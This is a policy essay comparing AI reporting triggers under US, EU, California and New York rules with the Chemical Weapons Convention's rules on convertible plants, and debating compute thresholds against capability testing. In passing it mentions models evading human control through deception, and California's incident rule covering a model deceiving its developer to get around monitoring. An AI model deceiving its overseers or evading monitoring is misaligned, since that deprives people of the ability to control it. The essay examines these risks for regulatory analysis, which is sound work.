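Suppose owners must report changes to their equipment every year. Each report describes the plant as it stood on 31 December and is due the following 31 March. Inspectors visit each plant every two years and would recognise a conversion if they saw one. They last came on 1 January 2027 and will return on 1 January 2029. After a warning, governments need three months to investigate and act. At three plants, work on a conversion begins on 1 February 2027.

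| Conversion time | Work finished | Report of 31 March 2028 | Inspection of 1 January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 March 2027 | 13 months too late | 22 months too late |
| 9 months | 1 November 2027 | 5 months too late | 14 months too late |
| 30 months | 1 August 2029 | 16 months early | 7 months early |

Only the 30-month plant can safely be exempt. If neighbouring states take three months to respond, the report would leave them 13 months to spare, and the inspection would leave them four. For the nine-month plant, both the report and the inspection would come after production could have begun.

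If work begins on 1 January, it does not appear in a report until 15 months later. A response takes another three months, so an exemption is safe only for conversions that take more than 18 months, and only if the owner reports honestly. An owner who is converting a plant to make weapons will probably lie, and then only an inspection could reveal the work. Inspections are two years apart and work might begin the day after one, so with the response time the conversion would have to take more than 27 months.

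If owners had to give 180 days' notice before altering equipment, an honest owner would report the one-month conversion about seven months before finishing it, which is more than enough warning. A dishonest owner would give no notice, but inspectors who later found the new equipment could prove a breach without showing what the owner meant to do with it.

Converting a plant in stages weakens its exemption, even if the total work takes just as long. If the owner of the 30-month plant spends 24 months on upgrades that nobody has to report, only six months of work remain and the plant is no longer safely exempt. A verifier would therefore have to estimate its conversion time again after each upgrade.

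By this measure, the Convention's rules for weapons factories awaiting destruction were fairly strong. If inspectors came four times a year at even intervals and a response again took three months, an exemption would be safe for any conversion that took more than six months. Seals on the equipment could give earlier warning. The rules for OCPFs fail the test, because each plant gets a routine inspection only about once every 33 years on average, and annual reports don't describe the equipment. Any warning would have to come from other sources, such as intelligence or a tip from an employee.

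### The case for exempting ordinary plants

Given enough time and money, a government could turn an empty field into a weapons factory. A rule about what a plant "could" make therefore has to exclude some future work, or it would cover everything. Even with a short time limit, a rule with no exemption for further work would cover most of the chemical industry, because much of the equipment in a weapons factory is also used in civilian plants.

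A state must close its chemical weapons factories within 90 days of joining the Convention and then destroy them, unless it gets permission to convert them. If the definition of a weapons factory had covered every plant that could make a nerve agent after some rebuilding, governments would have had to demolish factories that make medicines and pesticides, and no state with a chemical industry would have joined.

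The treaty also protects civilian chemistry. Article VI gives states the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and requires them to apply the industry rules without hampering economic or technological development. Under Article VIII, the OPCW must inspect in the least intrusive way that still achieves its aims, and may request only the information it needs. A full inventory of every factory's equipment would be hard to reconcile with these limits, particularly because it could reveal how a company makes its products.

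More declarations would also stretch inspectors across more plants, and many visits might go to plants of little relevance, as critics of West Germany's registers pointed out. The OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections between 1997 and August 2025, or roughly 170 a year. Many of the extra declarations would rest on an engineer's guess about conversion time, which an inspector could question but could not prove wrong.

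The argument from demolition supports a narrow definition of a weapons factory, but it has little bearing on a duty to declare, because a declared plant stays open and its owner faces only some paperwork and perhaps a visit. The OPCW's paper for the United Nations already describes OCPFs as facilities that "may be capable of manufacturing chemical weapons-related materials", and thousands of companies have accepted being listed as such. The arguments from confidentiality and limited inspections do apply to declarations, but they are much stronger against requiring a detailed inventory for every plant than against requiring notice from the few owners who could convert their plants in weeks.

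## What triggers reporting under AI laws?

AI laws usually give a dangerous capability as the reason for a reporting duty, but use the amount of computation spent on training to decide who must report. Developers know how much computing power they have set aside before training starts, but they can't test the model's capabilities until later. Some laws add a revenue test so that only large companies carry the heaviest duties. The laws in Europe and California also require a report after certain harmful events, regardless of earlier predictions about the model.

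### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by what it could do. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as making it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical or biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model that someone could easily modify to perform this well also met the definition. Safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model.

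The order told the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports within 90 days. A company developing such a model, or showing an intent to develop one, would have to report its training plans, who held the weights and how it protected them. It would also have to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. But the order gave the government 270 days to write guidelines for those tests, so the reports were due to begin before there was an agreed way to apply the definition.

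The drafters therefore included an interim test. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting rules would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

The interim test did not use any part of the capability definition. Read literally, it covered a weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but not a language model trained with 9 × 10²⁵, however dangerous the language model was. The lower threshold for biological data accounted for capability indirectly, by treating the type of training data as a sign of what a model might be able to do.

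Under a separate duty, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (a group of machines linked closely enough to work on one task) had to report its existence, location and computing power. The interim definition covered machines in a single data centre, joined by connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

At that maximum, a cluster would need 10⁶ seconds, or just under 12 days, to carry out 10²⁶ operations. Real training is slower, and at 40 per cent of the maximum it would take about 29 days. The duty to report clusters worked like a capability trigger with a conversion time of roughly a month. A company that used such a cluster only to detect bank fraud would still have had to report it, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require the owner of an idle chemical plant to report the plant.

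The order also told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented computing power from them to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Many of these customers would be beyond the reach of an American reporting duty, so the government would learn about them from the cloud companies.

### The proposed rule of 2024

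In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. It proposed a permanent rule that September (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal repeated the order's capability definition but based the reporting requirement on two "applicable activities": conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large cluster.

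BIS proposed raising the connection speed in the cluster test to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. Under the interim test, an owner with two linked sites of 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second each would have had nothing to report. The proposed rule would have counted the sites together if the link was fast enough. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

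Companies would have sent a notice in the middle of January, April, July and October, covering the past quarter and any plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions. Companies would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct incomplete answers, and seven days to answer follow-up questions.

For seven quarters after a report, a company would also have had to confirm each quarter if it had nothing new to report. BIS could then have distinguished companies that had stopped the reportable activity from those that had forgotten to report, which the OPCW often cannot do with chemical plants.

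The six-month forecast would have given good warning of long-planned training runs, but less warning of sudden ones. Suppose a company sends its April notice and decides a week later to train a model in May. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about six days on a cluster that has a maximum of 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second and works at 40 per cent of that rate. The company would not have to report the run until 15 July, about two months after it finished.

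The proposal was also unclear about training in stages. It defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. If a developer used 7 × 10²⁵ operations in the first stage and 5 × 10²⁵ in a later one, the total would exceed the threshold but neither stage would. Whether the developer had to report would depend on whether BIS treated the stages as one run.

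BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering its questions would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The burden was small because all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold, so the government would also have learned little about existing models at first.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). BIS never finalized its proposed rule, so the quarterly notices never began.

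### The voluntary scheme of 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, covers AI models based on their capability. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified set of tests to measure models' ability to carry out cyber operations, then decides which are "covered frontier models". The order has no compute threshold or revenue test.

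The order also places no reporting duty on developers. They may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that the designation itself is not voluntary because the NSA uses a benchmark developers cannot see or contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about the procedure, since the NSA shares its assessments only "as appropriate" and the order provides no appeal. This has limited practical effect while a developer can still refuse access, but a secret threshold would be a poor basis for a mandatory duty because companies could not tell when they had crossed it.

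The Congressional Research Service pointed to a different weakness, that major developers may decline to take part. It also noted that the administration had used stronger measures elsewhere, when it required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### High-impact capabilities in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets basic duties for all "general-purpose AI models" and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". It defines both groups by capability. A general-purpose model is one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

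The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a proxy for that definition because the Commission, which enforces these parts of the Act, thought it impossible to list every capability that a general-purpose model should have. The proxy is training compute above 10²³ FLOP combined with the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. The definition can still exclude a model above the threshold, such as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech, and include an unusually versatile model below it.

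Developers of ordinary general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, which the authorities can request. Only developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission that the model exists.

The European Commission's *Article 51* currently places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". Another article defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects this level to change as models improve. Because the definition is relative, a model that could help someone make a weapon may no longer meet it once better models overtake it, even though the model could still help make that weapon.

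The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be below the Act's threshold, but doubling its training data would make it exceed it.

A developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages, because compute is counted cumulatively. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its first large training run and counts any later development by the same company as part of the same model. A model released at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore cross the threshold a year later through further training.

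### When a developer must notify, and how it can object

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the requirement or of it becoming known that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before they start. If a company decides in March on a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that will begin in June, its notice is due in March or early April, before the model exists.

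The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company worked it out. A company whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use in case the total rises. The rule is still an activity trigger, but it applies to planned activity, so it gives much earlier warning than the tonnage rule for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

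The company can argue in its notice that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, but it has to supply evidence, such as test results, or forecast results if the model is unfinished. The Commission also advises it to describe the model's size, design, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so the argument is more likely to succeed for a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP than for one at 10²⁶.

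Adding or promising safeguards does not take a model out of the class or free its developer from the duty to notify. The Commission's view is that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests still carries the risk, and that the safeguards are part of managing it. Biden's order took the same position.

The company's duties continue while the Commission considers its objection. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the company, but the company must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission plans to reject the argument, the company may first see a draft of the decision and respond. Under the presumption, capability therefore remains the legal test, but the company must prove that its model does not meet it.

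### Models below the European threshold

The European Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, training data, performance and number of users. In its FAQ, the Commission also says that a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be decisive.

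The number of users is a poor measure of what a model can do, but it affects how much harm a fault could cause. A modest model built into thousands of products might therefore qualify. A company whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission can designate a model only if it finds it, and the law does not clearly say whether the developer must report it. Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, which could include a very efficient model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines, however, say that only compute thresholds currently trigger that notice, including a separate threshold for companies that modify other companies' models. On this reading, the efficient model is a systemic-risk model as soon as it has the capabilities, but its developer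 need not report it. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if the developer failed to notify the Commission. The developer's duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the developer may be fined. For a model designated on the Annex XIII criteria, the duties start only when the developer learns of the decision.

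### Research before release

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free.

Read literally, the exclusion would cover every model still in training, so no company would have to give notice before release. The Commission's advice to notify before training makes sense only if the exclusion does not cover models intended for the market. A company that trains a model for its own laboratory and never intends to release it would still have a strong argument that it owes no notice, even if the model were more capable than any on sale.

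The exclusion protects much ordinary research. To protect such research, the Commission also raised its threshold for general-purpose models to 10²³ FLOP after consulting the public. Several of the smaller models among its original examples came from universities and non-profit groups, and it decided that they were not typical of what the Act should cover.

### Will the European threshold change?

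The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without rewriting the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

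According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold, which is a proxy for systemic risk, among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026), kept the 10²⁵ threshold. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission, its AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by demanding information, testing models, requiring safety measures and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover. The office still prefers to start with technical discussions.

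### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or have started a training run that they intend to exceed that figure. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other major changes by the same developer. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

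California's law refers to capability in its description of catastrophic risk, which concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in a specified way, for example by giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon or by escaping its developer's control. A developer that meets the law's compute test is covered even if it shows that its model lacks these capabilities. The test is therefore stricter than the EU's presumption, which a company can contest.

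California requires all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. California therefore receives some information about models that companies use only internally, which the EU might not receive. But the state has no equivalent of the EU's notice before training.

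The revenue test exempts small companies from some reporting, but revenue is a weak indicator of danger. For example, a new laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and earned $100 million in its first year would have to publish the basic report when it released the model, but would not have to submit summaries of internal risk to the state. An older company with $600 million in revenue would have to submit them for a less capable model, provided that model was also trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

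California does not require an outside audit. Large developers decide how much to use independent evaluators, but they must disclose the extent of that use. The state therefore relies heavily on the companies' own assessments, and its main checks are fines and whistleblower protections.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The original bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. The amended law follows California in combining the 10²⁶ threshold with $500 million in revenue. This replaces a measure of activity, spending on training, with a measure of company size. The two can differ because a company can spend heavily on training long before it has many customers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial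 Services will oversee it.

Illinois legislators have taken up a bill on the same subject, SB 315, so developers may have to report to a third state.

The federal government has tried to stop states from writing such rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to block one. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described federal requirements to test models before release as proposals.

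### Reports after an incident

A duty to report incidents applies only after an incident has happened, so it does not require anyone to predict what a model can do. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours.

California's definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes injury or death. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In that case, the developer reports a capability or tendency that the model has revealed through its actions, even if nobody was hurt.

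California requires a report of stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, although a thief could keep the weights for months before using them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models would give much earlier warning, because it asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission published a reporting template for these developers in November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

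These duties still depend on the compute threshold, because they apply only to developers the law already covers. If a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP helped someone carry out a serious attack, its developer would have no duty to report under California's rule. The EU's rule for systemic-risk models would apply only if the model had high-impact capabilities or the Commission had designated it. The authority that could lower a threshold may therefore never learn of an incident that shows it is too high.

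### The rules as of October 2026

| Rule | Capability in the definition or purpose | What triggers the duty | Kind of trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health | Training above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological models); possessing a large cluster | Activity; possession | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| Commerce Department's proposed rule | Same as the order | A training run above 10²⁶ operations, or acquiring a large cluster, including plans for the next six months | Activity; possession | Never made final |
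| US Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | NSA designation using classified tests, with no duty to report | Capability | In force; participation is voluntary |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Capabilities matching the most advanced models | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP; Commission designation; serious incidents | Activity; capability and reach; event | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
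| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Training above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties; critical safety incidents | Activity; size; event | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | Training above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million; safety incidents | Activity; size; event | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

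## Can training compute or testing show what an AI model can do?

Training compute gives a regulator an early but rough sign that a model may be dangerous. This sign becomes less reliable each year as developers learn to reach the same performance with less compute. Testing shows more about what the finished model can do, but it comes later and can rarely prove that a model lacks a capability.

### The case for compute

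*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall at a fairly predictable rate as developers use more compute. Fewer errors usually mean greater ability, which usually means more risk. None of these links is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend using it mainly because it is practical.

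Training compute is a single number that a developer can easily estimate before training starts. A cloud company can check it from the chips a customer rented and the hours they ran, without seeing the data or the weights. With a given training method, a developer can't reduce the compute without making the model worse. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million at 10²⁶.

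*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lists nearly the same advantages. Heim is an author of both works, so their agreement is not independent support. Pistillo and colleagues add that the industry has no standard way to measure and report compute, and that companies might find creative ways to count it. Both works treat the threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, which should then determine the safeguards they need.

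Even people who want much stricter control of AI have settled for limits on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It says that limiting what models can do would be preferable, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if the only duty is to register a model, the worst result of a poor threshold is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This is a good defence of using compute to trigger reporting, but a weaker one if the same threshold brings expensive duties. The argument also leaves out the dangerous models that a threshold misses.

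Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so a new danger would probably appear first in a model above the threshold. That may be right, but the argument doesn't cover models that acquire the same capability with less compute a year or two later.

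### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that current compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Part of her evidence comes from a public ranking of open models, where models with fewer than 13 billion weights often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having about 4.5 per cent as many weights.

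These examples show that a model's size is a poor guide to its performance, but training compute depends on the amount of data as well as size. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as one with 120 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens. Some of the small models in the ranking may therefore have used more compute than their size suggests. Hooker's wider point still holds, because she also cites research showing that better data and training methods can replace compute.

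She adds that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She also notes that models far below the thresholds produce toxic text and leak private data. Her critics largely accept this last point. Heim and Koessler think that rules on privacy and copyright should cover every general-purpose model, whatever its compute, and would use the threshold only for large-scale harm.

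Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released that year. She would also combine compute with other measures in an index. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a shorter version of her argument for policymakers, also recommends clearer rules on how to count operations. A percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it has the same flaw as the European Union's relative definition of high-impact capabilities: a dangerous model could stop being covered as others overtake it.

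The US Commerce Department received a similar objection to its proposed reporting rule in 2024. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that a high-performing model trained with little compute could be riskier than a weak one trained with a lot. It asked the department to base reporting requirements on models' performance, with thresholds that change as models do.

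The centre is right that performance is more relevant than compute, because it is more directly related to the danger. But the centre did not name a test or a score that would trigger the reporting duty. The proposed rule also asked companies to report training they planned for the next six months, before there is a model to test.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic progress refers to improvements in model design, training methods and data that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Several estimates put the efficiency gain at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three sources that found the compute needed for a given performance halved every six to eight months, a gain of 2.8 to 4 times a year.

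The three sources used very different evidence. One was a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Another, *The Price of Progress* (2025), used the cost of running models rather than training them. It found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. When it looked only at open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and removed the fall in hardware costs, the remaining decline was about threefold a year.

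Other estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They found faster efficiency gains than earlier work had, though their results were broadly consistent with it. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the gain may be tenfold a year or more, and that changing some statistical assumptions could move some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

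The highest estimate here, a 60-fold gain a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, then takes a weighted average across the levels. One commenter in the paper's online discussion thought 60-fold too high but also considered threefold too low, because estimates based on initial training alone leave out distillation and later improvements. The rate of catching up is the relevant one for a regulator who wants to know how soon others could copy a dangerous model.

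The effect on a threshold is simple to work out. If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ gᵗ

For a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations, this gives:

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
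| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

With a threefold gain, a developer could match the original model after about 25 months while staying below the European threshold of 10²⁵. With a sixfold gain it would take about 15 months, and with a 60-fold gain less than seven.

The calculation assumes that the gain is the same every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Such progress comes in occasional jumps, so a threshold might hold for several years and then quickly become obsolete.

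It also assumes that the gain is the same for small and large training runs. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, which are tiny by current standards, the gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. If gains are generally smaller for smaller training runs, the lower right of the table exaggerates the decline.

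The compute needed to train a model with a dangerous skill may not fall at the same rate as the compute needed for general performance. A developer who wants to catch up also needs to know the new methods, which their inventors may keep secret. Heim and Koessler add that society may become better at defending itself. They therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as the fastest rate at which a regulator might need to lower a threshold, and think that a slower reduction, or even an increase, could be right.

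DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a third of the European threshold, yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* places it near the state of the art as of August 2025.

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, because companies keep spending more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. The threshold can therefore wrongly include more models and wrongly miss more models at the same time. If training became six times as efficient each year, lowering a 10²⁶ threshold to 4.6 × 10²³ after three years would keep it at the same capability. But Pistillo and colleagues counted more than 200 models that already exceeded 10²³, and the lower threshold would cover many of them.

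### Gains that the training figure leaves out

A developer can also make a model more capable without another large training run. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the answers of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this can give a model comparable abilities with much less compute, perhaps keeping it below a threshold. The smaller model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one, but its own training figure may not include that compute.

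Developers improve a model after its initial training, for example by fine-tuning it, finding better ways to prompt it or connecting it to tools. Pistillo and colleagues report that such methods can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. With a 20-fold gain, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold, could perform like one trained with 10²⁶.

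Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommended counting only the initial training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the compute, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They suggested setting the threshold lower to allow for later gains. In 2024 they thought such gains were unlikely to let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

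Models that reason at length before answering have since made that expectation look doubtful. Inference is the work a computer does when someone uses a model. A model can use more inference on a hard problem by writing out long chains of reasoning or trying many solutions and picking the best. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference has about the same effect as a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in initial training.

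Under this rule, using 10,000 times as much inference compute adds 4 × 0.7, or 2.8, to the exponent of the equivalent training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then perform like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸, or about 6 × 10²⁶, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. A model trained with a tenth of the compute in the European threshold could therefore perform like one well above the American figure.

The main limit is that many methods reach a plateau, after which more inference adds nothing. Ord thinks this limit is weakening, since OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Cost is another limit, because the user pays for inference each time and running every task at the highest setting would be very expensive. But someone planning a single cyberattack needs that setting for only a few tasks.

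Regulators could include inference compute in the threshold, but the total would then depend on how people use the model. A developer can't know that in advance, and the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord suggests a second threshold instead, perhaps at 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make good use of extra inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing rules it compared attaches a duty to inference. It favors keeping compute thresholds as a preliminary screen for models in training.

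### What a test can prove

Most capability tests are either benchmarks or red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that gives a score, which makes models easy to compare. Red-teaming is less constrained and goes deeper, but its results are harder to compare because two teams may try different things.

A test's result depends on elicitation, which is how hard testers work to get the model's best performance. The same model may fail when a tester only asks a question but succeed when given examples, a search tool or an hour to reason. Small changes in a question's wording can also change the answer. Heim and Koessler recommend applying fine-tuning and other improvements during testing because users will have the improved version.

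A test result is a lower bound on a model's capability. A model that completes a task in a fair test can do that task, but a model that fails might still succeed with different instructions, better tools or a larger budget.

Suppose testers ask a model to carry out a simulated attack 100 times, and it fails each time. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 3 per cent of the time would still fail all 100 attempts in about one in 20 such tests. An attacker who ran that model 1,000 times could expect about 30 successes. More attempts would narrow the uncertainty, but they would not show what the model could do with a better tool invented next year.

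A benchmark score can also be too high if the questions and answers were in the training data, because the model may be repeating the answers rather than solving the problems. Pistillo and colleagues note that testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is even harder, because it requires rare expertise and information that governments want to keep secret.

### Capability triggers inside companies

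Several developers already use capability triggers despite these difficulties. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each describes levels of dangerous capability and ties them to stronger security and tighter controls on release. These are company policies, so reaching a level requires the company to protect the model but does not by itself create a legal duty to report it.

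OpenAI's handling of cyber capabilities in 2026 shows how such a trigger works. In February, OpenAI treated a launch as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the next level up, "Critical". It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, but planned to give only a small group of testers its full cyber capabilities.

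The phrase "cannot rule out" is a sensible standard because tests set only a lower bound on what a model can do. A company that waits for a test to demonstrate a capability may act too late, since the model may already have it. OpenAI acted on doubt and had stricter controls in place 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. But tests can almost never rule out a capability completely, so someone has to judge how much doubt is enough to justify stricter controls.

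The case also shows that test results can come late. OpenAI reached its conclusion two days before the release began, whereas the European rules require a developer to send notice based on planned compute, before the model exists.

### Where tests stop working

A test that was once hard can become too easy to be useful. Ho and colleagues describe the relation between a model's capability C and its score on a benchmark of difficulty D with an S-shaped curve:

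score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

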